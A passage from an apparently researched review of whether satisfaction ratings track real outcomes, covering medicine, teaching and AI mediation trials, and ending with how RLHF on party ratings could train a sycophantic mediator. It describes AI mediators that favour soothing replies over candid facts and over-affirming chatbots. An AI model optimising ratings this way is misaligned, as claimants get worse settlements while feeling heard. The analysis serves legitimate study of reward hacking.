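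Fenton and colleagues divided patients into four groups by satisfaction and looked at their medical care the following year. They also used death records to follow 36,428 of these patients for an average of 3.9 years. The most satisfied quarter spent 8.8% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. Their risk of death was 26% higher, with a margin of error from 5% to 53%. These figures account for age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of health care.

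One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs that do little good and sometimes cause harm. But Fenton and colleagues had no record of what patients had asked for or whether any treatment had contributed to a death. Another is that very ill people depend more on their doctors and are more grateful to them. When the researchers excluded the sickest patients, the difference in the risk of death rose to 44%, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

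Some of the same researchers studied the question again with a larger sample. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019) covered 92,952 people from 2000 to 2015 and counted only deaths during each person's two years of participation. In the earlier study, more than half of the deaths came over two years after patients rated their care, by which time their opinions could have changed.

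The association appeared again, but only after the researchers adjusted for health status. When they adjusted only for characteristics such as age, sex and income, the most satisfied patients were no more likely to die than the least satisfied. With health status added, the most satisfied had 57% higher odds of dying, and with smoking, chronic conditions and use of health care also added, 59% higher odds. Further analysis found the association only in women.

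The theory that doctors harm patients by indulging them does not easily explain why only women would suffer. Jerant and colleagues suspect that some characteristic of highly satisfied women may put them at greater risk. The adjustment for health could also have created part of the association. A cheerful woman may overrate both her doctor and her own health, and the adjustment would then compare her with women who are healthier than she is. Adjusting for the number of chronic conditions should have corrected some of this error, but patients reported those conditions themselves.

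### Hospitals with better ratings

Other research, however, has linked favourable patient reports to better care. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014) reviews studies that link better patient experiences to closer adherence to treatment, better clinical outcomes, safer hospitals and less use of health care. The Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?* describes an analysis by Harvard researchers in which hospitals with higher ratings had lower rates of death and readmission. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* reports that Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, spent $2,698 less per patient on major surgery at highly rated hospitals, mostly because patients needed less care afterwards.

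These findings are compatible with Fenton's, because some of them compare hospitals and his compare patients. A hospital with enough good nurses may satisfy its patients and keep more of them alive, even if its most satisfied patients are not the ones who do best. Average ratings can therefore help someone choose a hospital, but one patient's praise is a poor guide to whether the treatment was right. The group averages in Albuquerque called for the same caution.

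Even average satisfaction may be a poor measure of the quality of care. Patient Safety Learning's *Hospital ratings often depend more on nice rooms than on health care* summarises research by the sociologist Cristobal Young on more than 3,000 American hospitals. Hospitals with lower death rates scored only about two points higher on patient satisfaction than the others, and hospitality mattered much more. Patients can tell whether a room is clean and a nurse is kind, but few know whether their hospital's death rate is higher than it should be.

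### Paying hospitals by survey

Medicare adjusts hospitals' payments partly according to a patient survey called HCAHPS. Time's *The Obamacare Quirk That Is Fueling the Opioid Epidemic* reports that the survey made up 30% of a hospital's performance score in the 2015 fiscal year. Pain management was one of eight equally weighted parts of the survey, so it accounted for less than 4% of the score. Critics feared that even this small share would encourage doctors to prescribe too many opioids.

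In a 2014 survey cited by Time, over 48% of doctors reported prescribing inappropriate narcotic painkillers because of questions about patient satisfaction. A hospital doctor interviewed for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic* described the pressure as an attitude that "pain should be controlled, doesn't matter what dose". This is direct testimony that behaviour changed, though doctors who regret their prescribing have an obvious reason to blame a government survey. Medicare disputed the link between satisfaction surveys and opioid prescribing.

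Researchers have found little sign that prescribing more opioids brings better ratings. AJMC's *HCAHPS Pain Scores Not Associated With Opioid Prescribing After Surgery* covers a 2017 study in Michigan in which the hospitals that prescribed least had an average pain management score of 69.5, compared with 69.1 for those that prescribed most. Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021), in *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, found no change in satisfaction after a New York hospital began prescribing fewer opioids for hip surgery. They compared 88 earlier patients with only 25 later ones, so they could have missed a modest fall in satisfaction.

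These studies do not show that the payments were harmless. A doctor who believes that refusing opioids will hurt the hospital's score may prescribe them even if that belief is false. To find out whether the payments changed prescribing, researchers would need to compare hospitals that faced the incentive with similar ones that did not, before and after it began. Medicare had tied payments to ratings without monitoring opioid use in hospitals, where critics most expected harm. In its 2019 *Report to the Congress*, MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, was still suggesting that policymakers might want Medicare to track that use.

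The evidence about scans is somewhat better. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors were more likely to order advanced imaging for acute low back pain when their pay depended more on patient satisfaction. Such scans often have little medical benefit. This is closer to strong decoupling than anything in the opioid studies, although doctors who accept such contracts may differ from those who don't.

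The payments may not even have raised satisfaction. The American Hospital Association summarised a study of scores from 2008 to 2014 in which patient experience improved more slowly after the payment programme started than before. Hospitals may already have made the easy improvements, or the sums may have been too small to matter.

Medicare stopped counting the pain questions towards payment. According to the U.S. Pain Foundation, a patients' group that opposed the change, the survey would also ask from January 2018 how often staff had talked about patients' pain, instead of how well they had controlled it. The new wording gives doctors less reason to overprescribe, but a hospital could score well by discussing pain often and leaving it untreated. A mediation survey that asks only whether the mediator listened has the same weakness.

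### Professors whose students did worse later

The United States Air Force Academy is an unusually good place to study student ratings because its students cannot choose their teachers in core courses. When Carrell and West (2010) studied it in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, the registrar assigned students to classes at random, so stronger students could not seek out particular professors. Everyone taking a course followed the same syllabus and sat the same exam. Students also had to take later courses that built on the earlier ones, so those with a bad calculus teacher still had to take more mathematics.

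Carrell and West used data on 10,534 students and 421 teachers between 2000 and 2007. They estimated how much each introductory calculus professor raised students' marks in that course and in later courses that required calculus. Professors differed by similar amounts on both measures. A professor one standard deviation higher in teaching quality raised marks by about 0.05 standard deviations, a small effect for any one course.

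Carrell and West ranked the professors and found that those with higher student ratings tended to have students who got better marks in the introductory course (a correlation of .36) but worse marks in later ones (−.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

On these figures, a college that promoted calculus teachers based on their ratings would tend to promote those who prepared students less well. This doesn't show that professors lowered their standards to please students. Carrell and West did not observe the classes or compare professors who had more to gain from good ratings with those who had less. They suggest that less experienced teachers may have kept closer to the exam, which all the teachers saw in advance, while experienced ones taught the subject more broadly. An earlier version of their work, which covered more subjects, reported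 a milder finding, that ratings were poor predictors of later achievement. But *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) also found a negative relationship between ratings and later achievement at Bocconi University in Milan, where students were again randomly assigned to classes.

*Meta-analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) found no significant correlation between students' ratings of their teachers and how much the students learned. Universities had relied for decades on more encouraging figures. These came from large courses in which many classes took a common exam, so researchers could check whether the classes with the best-rated teachers got the highest marks. A 1981 meta-analysis of such studies put the average correlation at .43. The 2017 paper re-examined that evidence and found that the high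 average came mostly from studies with very few classes. Small studies produce erratic correlations, and journals are more likely to publish the impressive ones. The larger studies showed little or no relationship.

A correlation near zero means that ratings don't help to identify good teachers. It does not mean that better teaching makes students unhappy.

### When learning more feels like learning less

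Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (2019). They randomly split about 150 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard into two groups for two class sessions. In one session, the first group heard a polished lecture while the second worked through the same problems in small teams before the instructor explained the answers. The groups swapped methods for the other session. After each class, students said how much they felt they had learned and took a multiple-choice test.

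Students scored about half a standard deviation higher on the test after working through the problems themselves than after a lecture. Yet they felt they had learned more from the lecture, by a similar margin. A student watching an expert solve a problem can easily mistake the expert's fluency for her own understanding, but she notices her mistakes when she struggles with the problem herself. An instructor who chose between the two methods by students' ratings would have chosen the lecture, which taught them less.

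The experiment shows what pressure for high ratings would favour, which correlations between different teachers cannot show. Because nobody was rewarding the instructors for ratings, it isn't evidence that teachers give in to that pressure. Explaining the discomfort in advance may partly close the gap. In a later course, an instructor explained early in the term why effort can feel like failure, and most of the students who answered a survey said that their view of active learning had improved. A mediator could similarly warn a party that hearing about the weak points in an offer will be uncomfortable, and explain why it is worth doing.

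### What loosens the link

These fields suggest three conditions under which ratings are likely to drift away from results:

- the result comes after the rating;
- the person giving the rating cannot see the result, or cannot recognise it;
- the person has no similar case to compare it with.

Timing mattered at the Air Force Academy because students rated their calculus professors before taking the later courses that would show how much they had learned. Patients likewise judge a prescription before they know its long-term effects. In mediation, claimants usually fill in the survey before the defendant has paid. A second survey later would help detect non-payment, since claimants would almost certainly notice it.

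Asking people later would not help with results that they cannot see. The Harvard students took their test straight after class and still misjudged what they had learned. A claimant who never hears about treble damages may be just as satisfied a year later.

The lack of a comparison probably misled the negotiation students, who knew their own points but not anyone else's. The convicted defendants Casper and colleagues interviewed often had a comparison, which may be one reason their ratings followed results more closely than small claims litigants' ratings did.

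All three conditions are common in small claims mediation, but they don't affect both sides equally. A company that settles fifty similar claims a year knows roughly what they cost and can tell whether a settlement is good for it. The customer has only one claim and judges largely by how the mediator treated her. If both fill in the same survey, a mediator who wants high ratings from both may do best by favoring the company in the settlement while showing the customer more sympathy.

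## Tests of AI mediators and negotiating agents

An AI mediator is in some ways easier to test than a human one, because researchers can run the same system in many disputes, keep every message, and score each agreement against priorities that the parties stated beforehand. But most trials have recorded either how people felt or what they obtained. None of the trials below tested an AI mediator with two people who had something to settle and reported both their satisfaction and the quality of the terms they agreed to.

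### An AI mediator in a dispute over a jersey

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, measured results but reported no satisfaction ratings. They had 164 people in the United States play an online seller in a dispute with a customer. The customer claims to have received the wrong basketball jersey, the seller has refused a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. The language model GPT-4o played every customer. Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human one and some had none. The human mediators were 50 untrained people recruited through the same website as the sellers, and they could earn a bonus if the two sides reached a good agreement.

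The AI mediator used two models. A small one read each new message and rated the need to intervene from one to ten. If the score was above seven, a larger model, GPT-5, wrote to both parties.

| Mediator | Disputes | Settled | Ended in impasse | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 29 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 27 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 21 | 29 | 58.0% |

Disputes with an AI mediator ended in impasse least often, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = .53).

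Hale and Gratch also scored the terms. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among four issues: the refund, the customer's review, the seller's own review and an apology. The customer always had the same priorities, with 57 points on the refund. The average seller put 39 points on refusing the refund and 30 on getting the customer's review removed. If the seller gave a full refund, both withdrew their reviews and both apologised, the customer would score 86 and an average seller about 45, or 131 in total. If the seller instead refused the refund and kept her own review up, with the other terms unchanged, she would score 100 and the customer 13. The seller would much prefer this second deal, even though its total is lower, at 113.

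The AI mediator's advantage over the human mediators grew as the two sides' priorities differed more, which gave them more room to trade. This interaction was marginal for joint gain (p = .056) and significant for the seller's own points (p = .04). It is the best evidence so far that an AI mediator can improve terms. But an impasse counted as zero points, so the AI mediator may have produced more agreements where there was most to gain, rather than better ones. The scores also depend on how sellers ranked their priorities at the start, and those rankings correlated at only .58 on average with the ones they gave afterwards.

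The AI mediator proposed a trade-off after 38% of the parties' messages, and the human mediators after 7%. The AI mediator's proposals were specific, such as a return for a full refund with the customer paying the postage. One human mediator wrote only that both sides "will have to make some compromises". Both kinds of mediator could see each side's priorities, which a real mediator has to find out by asking. The AI mediator also did more active listening, and its average message served about three purposes, while the average human message served one. A good AI mediator can therefore be attentive and also make useful proposals. But because the AI mediator did both, the trial can't show which of them helped, and in a satisfaction survey the parties might have given it high ratings for the listening alone.

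Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from .24 to .18, on a scale from zero to one, after the AI mediator intervened, but did not fall significantly after a human mediator did. The drop after the AI's interventions might have happened anyway, so Hale and Gratch picked out the moments in unmediated disputes when the AI would have intervened. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those moments either. However, another language model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed moderately with human readers' on anger (a correlation of .58) but hardly at all on sadness (.10) or fear (.03). Sellers who wrote more calmly may still have resented the outcome, and did not necessarily get a better deal.

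### Human mediators who acted like a language model

An earlier study with the same scenario measured both ratings and results, but all of its mediators were human. For *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 98 disputes in which people played the buyer, the seller and the mediator. The buyers and sellers then completed the Subjective Value Inventory, Curhan and colleagues' survey of negotiators' feelings. Afterwards, the researchers had GPT-4o read each conversation without the mediator's messages and mark where it would have intervened.

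Buyers and sellers gave higher ratings on all four parts of the survey when their mediator had intervened at about the same points as the model. The match in timing explained between 2% and 12% of the variation in their ratings. For the half of the mediators whose timing was closest to the model's, 11% of disputes ended in impasse, compared with 29% for the other half, but the link between timing and impasse was not quite significant (p = .08). A closer match between the mediator's and the model's reasons for intervening did predict fewer impasses (p = .013).

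The timing result may just reflect how easy the disputes were. The measure counts the mediator and the model as a perfect match if neither would have intervened, which is most likely in an easy dispute that was going to settle anyway. In a heated dispute, the model would intervene often, which gives the human many chances to differ from it. Elsewhere in the same paper, a language model did find much more need for intervention in disputes that later ended in impasse. The measure of reasons is less open to this objection, because it leaves out disputes in which the human never intervened.

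In this study, people who settled gave clearly higher ratings on every part of the survey than people who did not. But whether a dispute settles is a crude measure of the result. The study did not report whether people with better settlements were more satisfied than people with worse ones, which someone choosing a mediator by its ratings would need to know.

Hale and colleagues also asked 106 onlookers to compare messages written by a language model with messages written by untrained mediators for the same disputes. Seventy-one preferred the model's message. The onlookers had no stake in the disputes and could judge only whether a message looked helpful.

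### Trust without a negotiation

Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, studied the private conversation that a mediator may have with each party before the parties meet, and measured only ratings. Students imagined a disagreement with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests, then spent eight to ten minutes preparing for it with either a professional mediator or a chatbot built on GPT-4o.

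The chatbot and the professionals raised students' trust by about the same amount. But 36.6% of the chatbot's messages contained affirmation, compared with 18.9% of the professionals', and users often said the chatbot was "too positive". A second model checked every message before the student saw it, but rejected only 2.6%. Each affirming message was harmless by itself, and the check did not cover their combined effect.

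Bergen and Kraus then told the chatbot to affirm less, question vague answers and ask students how realistic their hopes were. They tested the new version on another group.

| | Professional mediator | First chatbot | Revised chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Messages with affirmation | 18.9% | 36.6% | 16.8% |
| Trust, before and after (out of 5) | 3.09 to 3.73 | 2.80 to 3.47 | 3.00 to 3.41 |
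| Confidence in a good outcome for everyone | 3.18 to 3.91 | 3.27 to 4.07 | 3.68 to 4.09 |

Trust rose less with the revised chatbot, and the gain was no longer statistically significant. Bergen and Kraus suggest that affirming people less may reduce rapport somewhat, even when it prepares them better. The results are only weak evidence for this, because the groups were tiny and the researchers did not compare the two chatbots directly.

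It is also unclear whether the affirmation did any harm. Students who used the first chatbot rated the three issues as slightly more important than before (by 0.20 points on average), while those who saw a professional rated them as less important (by 0.36). Bergen and Kraus interpret this as a sign that the chatbot's users were becoming less willing to compromise. That may be right, but a student who has realised how much quiet hours matter to her may also be better at trading them for something else. Settling the question would require a negotiation, which the students never had.

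### Better prices that clients hardly noticed

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured both participants' ratings and their results, but each of its AI agents bargained for one person, whereas a mediator serves both sides. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees, and Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled with one another without consulting the employees.

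Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. The employees gave their opinions of all four sets of deals before learning how the runs differed or which one would count. Anthropic then revealed that the run that counted was an all-Opus one. Its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

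For the same item, an agent running Opus, the stronger model, sold for $2.68 more on average than one running Haiku and bought for $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. In one pair of runs, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Yet people rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage.

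The fairness scores are poor evidence for that conclusion. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so 4 meant fair to both. If people thought half of the deals were grossly unfair in one direction and half in the other, the average would still be 4. If the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a Haiku agent that sold too cheaply would move the average one way and one that paid too much would move it the other way, so the two could cancel out even if everyone had noticed both.

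The satisfaction ratings don't have this problem, but they are imprecise. People were 0.217 points more satisfied with Opus on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about half a point either way, so the result is compatible with no difference or with quite a noticeable one. People also ranked the four runs by everything they had bought and sold. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run, a split that chance could easily produce. It is safer to say that people did not clearly notice the difference.

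Unlike most litigants, these participants could compare their results, because the survey showed them what their agents had bought and sold in all four runs. But the runs produced different collections of goods, and someone who badly wanted a bike could sensibly prefer the run in which she got one, whatever it cost. Price is a measure of outcome favourability, but it can fail to reveal a bad purchase, as when one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

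The finding about prices matters for mediation if the parties start to bring their own agents. A company could then have a stronger agent than its customer, and *Project Deal* gives some reason to doubt that the customer's satisfaction would reflect the difference. Customers would probably also know less about the models than the participants in *Project Deal*, who worked for the company that made them.

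### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator chooses what to say by predicting what people will approve of. Researchers at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine in 2024 as a way of finding common ground on public questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, review how it works and what might go wrong:

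1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A reward model, meaning a model trained to predict human ratings, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winner.
5. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

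The predictions came from a reward model, which the researchers trained during development on participants' rankings of several statements at a time. They trained the drafting model on statements that participants had rated highly. When they tested the parts of the system separately, the simulated election contributed most to people's approval. The Habermas Machine's success therefore comes largely from picking the draft that people will like.

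Participants preferred the AI system's statements to those written by human mediators. The system also produced its statements in seconds, while the mediators took minutes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI statements, a clear but modest lead. Participants also saw the AI statements as more impartial, and groups were less divided afterwards. After the round of criticism, the statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight, so the system was not simply siding with the majority.

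These are mostly ratings, but the Habermas Machine's goal was a statement that the group would endorse, so the ratings come close to measuring its success directly. Nobody gave up money or a legal claim by approving a paragraph about the voting age. In a dispute over $900, a party can endorse the wording of a settlement without knowing how much they are giving up, so the Habermas Machine's success doesn't show that the same method would produce good settlements.

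The statements were informative in groups of up to five, but Tessler and colleagues, some of whom built the system, warn that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups could produce short, bland statements with little substance. Such statements would do well in the simulated election because they offend nobody.

Other critics object to endorsement as a measure even in small groups. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises several who want participants to be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that the evidence for the Habermas Machine is "underdetermined". High approval could mean that people reasoned their way to common ground, or that the system found wording that nobody minded. The fall in division suggests that some people changed their views, but it doesn't show why.

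Flechtner recommends a measure from political science, the Deliberative Reason Index. Members of a group rate a list of arguments and rank a list of policies. For each pair of members, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings of the arguments and the correlation between their policy rankings. The index is one minus twice the average gap between the two correlations. If two people correlate at .6 on the arguments and .2 on the policies, the gap is .4 and their score is .2. The index can be high even when people disagree, as long as they disagree about the policies about as much as they disagree about the arguments.

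Flechtner applied the index to groups of five language models discussing topics from real citizens' assemblies. An automated measure of respect, justification and engagement gave the models' discussions 2.94 out of 4, almost the same as the 2.98 for a human comparison group. But the index rose by only about .03 when the models had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, compared with .10 in the human assemblies, and it fell on some ethically contested topics. This is a kind of decoupling, since discussions as courteous as human ones brought smaller gains in reasoning. The models were talking to one another, though, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether an AI mediator helps people reason. The index is also only one standard of outcome quality, because a consistent group can still reach a bad decision.

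### Feeling heard by a machine

If ratings depend on feeling heard, it matters whether a machine can make people feel that way. Yin, Jia and Wakslak tested this in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), which measured only ratings. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from AI, whoever had written it. It also reports that when the labels were accurate, the two effects cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by both.

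Later researchers have mostly confirmed that the AI label lowers ratings. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, cite an experiment in which AI wrote every reply but the experimenters randomly labelled some as human. People rated those as more empathetic, though less so if they suspected that AI had edited them. As the paper's title indicates, people who rate AI empathy higher may still choose a human. An AI mediation service could therefore have excellent ratings from its users while many other people avoid it.

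The size of the penalty depends on what people are rating. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathetic when they thought a human had written it. They also rated it more reliable, but no easier to understand. Advice labelled as from a human working with AI was rated no higher than advice labelled as from AI alone.

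For a mediator, it matters more whether people see it as neutral. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people thought a chatbot about half a standard deviation less neutral when they believed it was AI than when they believed it was human. That chatbot was trying to change their minds about health conspiracies, which a mediator would not do. The Habermas Machine's statements, by contrast, seemed more impartial than those of human mediators. How neutral people think a machine is probably depends on what it is doing.

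*AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* comes closer to mediation. The researchers showed people a heated online conversation followed by a facilitator's message, and varied only whether the facilitator was labeled AI or human. People rated the facilitator lower on warmth and competence when it was labeled AI, although this dislike was much weaker among people who had already encountered the AI facilitator. They preferred facilitators who validated emotions, found links between the two sides or encouraged each to see the other's view. These ratings came from spectators, and the researchers are still running a second experiment to test whether such messages improve live conversations.

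Telling people that they are dealing with an AI may do little when they already expect one. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that told users what they wanted to hear. Stating that it was AI made no significant difference to how people saw it. Warning them that it tended to flatter lowered their trust slightly, but they felt just as understood. If this holds for mediation, telling a party that the mediator's sympathy may be a performance would not make them feel less understood.

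The label matters when human and AI mediators are compared by satisfaction, because it can change a rating even when the mediator's messages and the terms are the same. Bergen and Kraus told their chatbot not to mention that it was AI unless a student asked, and Hale and Gratch told sellers at the end of the study which of the other parties had been AI. In either trial, an AI mediator identified as such from the start might have received lower ratings for equally good work.

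### Language models as the parties

Researchers can also have language models play the disputants instead of recruiting people. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, built a simulation from 330 real civil disputes in a database released by China's Supreme People's Court. They ran it more than 14,000 times with parties that behaved in different ways. The simulated parties said whether they accepted the final solution and how satisfied they were. A language model judged how far they had agreed and how likely they were to go to court, so both the satisfaction ratings and the results came from models rather than people.

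| All parties told to be | Accepted by everyone | Satisfaction (0–100) | Agreement on the issues (0–100) | Risk of going to court (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromising | 99% | 58.67 | 75.25 | 19.25 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.35 | 75.50 | 16.75 |
| Competing | 11% | 35.00 | 33.00 | 64.00 |
| No particular style | 82% | 54.77 | 70.96 | 24.00 |

Chen and colleagues found that accommodating parties, who put the other side's interests first, agreed as much as compromising parties did but were less satisfied. They call this surface-level consensus. It is the reverse of the health club case, because a dissatisfied party has accepted a settlement that looks successful from outside. The effect is less striking because parties with no assigned style, shown in the last row, had almost the same satisfaction as accommodating parties. Some of it may also come from the instructions, since a model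 told to sacrifice its interests has an obvious cue to report that it did.

In the simulation, the AI mediator did not need a good command of the law for the parties to accept its solution. In the standard version, it named only about 30% of the legal provisions that experts had listed for each dispute, or 36% when it could search for law, yet all the parties accepted the solution in 82% of the standard cases. Chen and colleagues did not test whether solutions were worse in cases where the mediator missed more law, and a settlement can be fair without citing every relevant provision.

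Satisfaction was also the hardest measure to judge. Three legal experts scored a sample of cases for each measure, and the researchers compared the majority view with the model's score. On a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement, the two agreed at .67 for the risk of going to court, .52 for agreement on the issues and only .36 for satisfaction. The experts agreed with one another on satisfaction no better (.34), so the low score hardly reflects a flaw specific to the model. Outsiders, whether people or models, are apparently poor at guessing how a party feels.

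A simulated party that takes part in the conversation may do somewhat better. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a report on a large competition between AI negotiators, used the Subjective Value Inventory to compare people's and AI agents' ratings of negotiations with the same kinds of counterpart. The two sets of ratings correlated at .54, which is good enough for screening early versions of a mediator but leaves about 70% of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

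### Services already handling disputes

Companies have started using AI to resolve disputes without waiting for better trials. Jupitice (2026), an Indian company, announced in September that its AI-powered platform had resolved more than 116,000 cases and held over 80,000 hearings. Those figures show that the platform is widely used, but they don't measure how participants rated it or how good the outcomes were. More than 3,000 human arbitrators and conciliators also work on the platform, so even good outcomes would not show how well the AI performs by itself.

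On 4 December, Resolution.inc (2026) launched a service that lets businesses, customers and AI agents settle disputes through mutual agreement and mediation. It is one of the first to treat AI agents as possible parties, which makes the unequal bargaining in *Project Deal* less hypothetical. If a customer writes her own messages while the business uses an agent, the mediator will face two parties of very different skill.

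Some services don't claim to be neutral. *Reso launches AI dispute platform for New Zealand HR* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a product for human resources and management teams that assesses workplace disputes and suggests how to respond. If Reso surveys its users, high satisfaction will show that employers like it, but the employees on the other side of those disputes may never be surveyed.

Regulators may ask for more evidence than companies have published voluntarily. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, place AI legal mediation in the high-risk category of the European Union's AI Act, which requires testing and risk assessment before a product goes on sale. They mean a system that takes a judge's place and proposes or imposes a solution, so a private service that only helps people talk might fall outside that category. Even for high-risk systems,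 companies do most of the assessment themselves, with considerable freedom in how they do it.

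## What a mediator trained on satisfaction surveys would learn

A company that runs an AI mediator will probably have plenty of satisfaction scores before it has any reliable way to judge its settlements. A party can fill in a survey in a minute, but working out what her claim was worth takes a lawyer. If the company only reads the scores, it may be misled, but training the mediator on them also changes what the mediator says to the next claimant.

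### From survey scores to a changed mediator

The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In mediation it would go roughly like this:

1. Parties mediate and rate their sessions.
2. The company trains a reward model, which reads a transcript and predicts the rating.
3. The mediator writes several possible replies to the same point in a dispute, and the reward model scores each one.
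4. The company adjusts the mediator so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely, then repeats steps 3 and 4 many thousands of times.

With a reward model, the company doesn't need to find a real claimant for every practice reply, but the mediator is trained on predicted ratings instead of the parties' own. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three kinds of reward. In mediation, they would be how good the settlement really is, how a party rates it, and how the reward model predicts she will rate it. Training raises the predicted rating. A more accurate reward model would predict the party's real rating more closely, but its predictions would also reflect whatever parties overlook. If claimants who never heard about treble damages rate their sessions highly, an accurate reward model will predict high ratings for sessions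 in which nobody mentions those damages.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how much training changes a model's behaviour in an idealised case. In this case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how hard the company trains the model, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. A mild preference among parties can therefore lead a mediator to give the preferred kind of reply almost every time. Suppose that a mediator answers overconfident claimants with sympathy alone 20% of the time, and otherwise adds an unwelcome fact about the case. If sympathy alone scores one point higher, training with β = 2 raises its share from 20% to 65%, and β = 4 raises it to 93%.

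Heavy training also favours the kind of reply that can score highest, even if another kind scores better on average. Suppose that all candid replies score 4.0, while half of the soothing ones score 3.0 and the other half 4.8, for an average of 3.9. Light training favours candid replies because their average is higher. Heavier training favours soothing replies because the mediator learns to write the kind that scores 4.8. A company that compared only the averages would wrongly expect heavy training to make the mediator more candid.

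A company that never trains on ratings gets a similar effect if it uses them to choose between finished versions of a mediator. In the roommate study, a developer who looked only at the rise in students' trust would have kept the first, over-affirming chatbot instead of the more questioning revision. The Habermas Machine makes the same kind of choice within a single conversation, by showing the group the draft with the highest predicted approval.

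Survey scores for mediation are also often nearly all high, as they were in Maryland. A reward model trained on such scores has little to learn from except the occasional low one, and the obvious lesson is to avoid whatever upset that person. That is sometimes rudeness and sometimes an accurate remark about a weak case.

### Ten units of effort

An invented example shows how far a mediator might neglect the settlement in pursuit of ratings. Suppose it has 10 units of effort to divide between making a party feel heard and improving the terms. Felt listening is the square root of the effort spent on it, and outcome quality is the square root of the effort spent on the terms, so each extra unit achieves less than the one before. The party's rating is:

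rating = 0.47 × felt listening + 0.20 × outcome quality

The two weights come from the federal arbitration study. Only their rough proportions matter here, because that study was about accepting awards, not satisfaction with a mediator.

If the mediator splits its effort evenly, felt listening and outcome quality are both 2.24 and the rating is 1.50. The rating is highest when an extra unit of effort would add the same amount to it whether spent on listening or on the terms. That happens when the ratio of effort on listening to effort on the terms equals the square of the ratio of their weights, (0.47 ÷ 0.20)², or about 5.5. The mediator then spends 8.5 units on listening and 1.5 on the terms. Its rating rises 8% to 1.62, while outcome quality falls 45% to 1.24.

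The answer depends heavily on how well parties can judge their results, because the better they can judge them, the more the outcome should count in their ratings. The table compares the rating-maximising split with an even one for different weights on the outcome, with the weight on listening fixed at 0.47.

| Weight on outcome | Effort on listening | Effort on terms | Change in rating | Change in outcome |
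|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9.6 | 0.4 | +19% | −71% |
| 0.20 | 8.5 | 1.5 | +8% | −45% |
| 0.30 | 7.1 | 2.9 | +2% | −24% |
| 0.40 | 5.8 | 4.2 | +0.3% | −8% |
| 0.47 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 3.8 | 6.2 | +0.7% | +11% |

Doubling the weight from 0.20 to 0.40 removes most of the damage. It also removes most of the mediator's incentive to abandon the even split, since doing so would raise its rating by only 0.3%.

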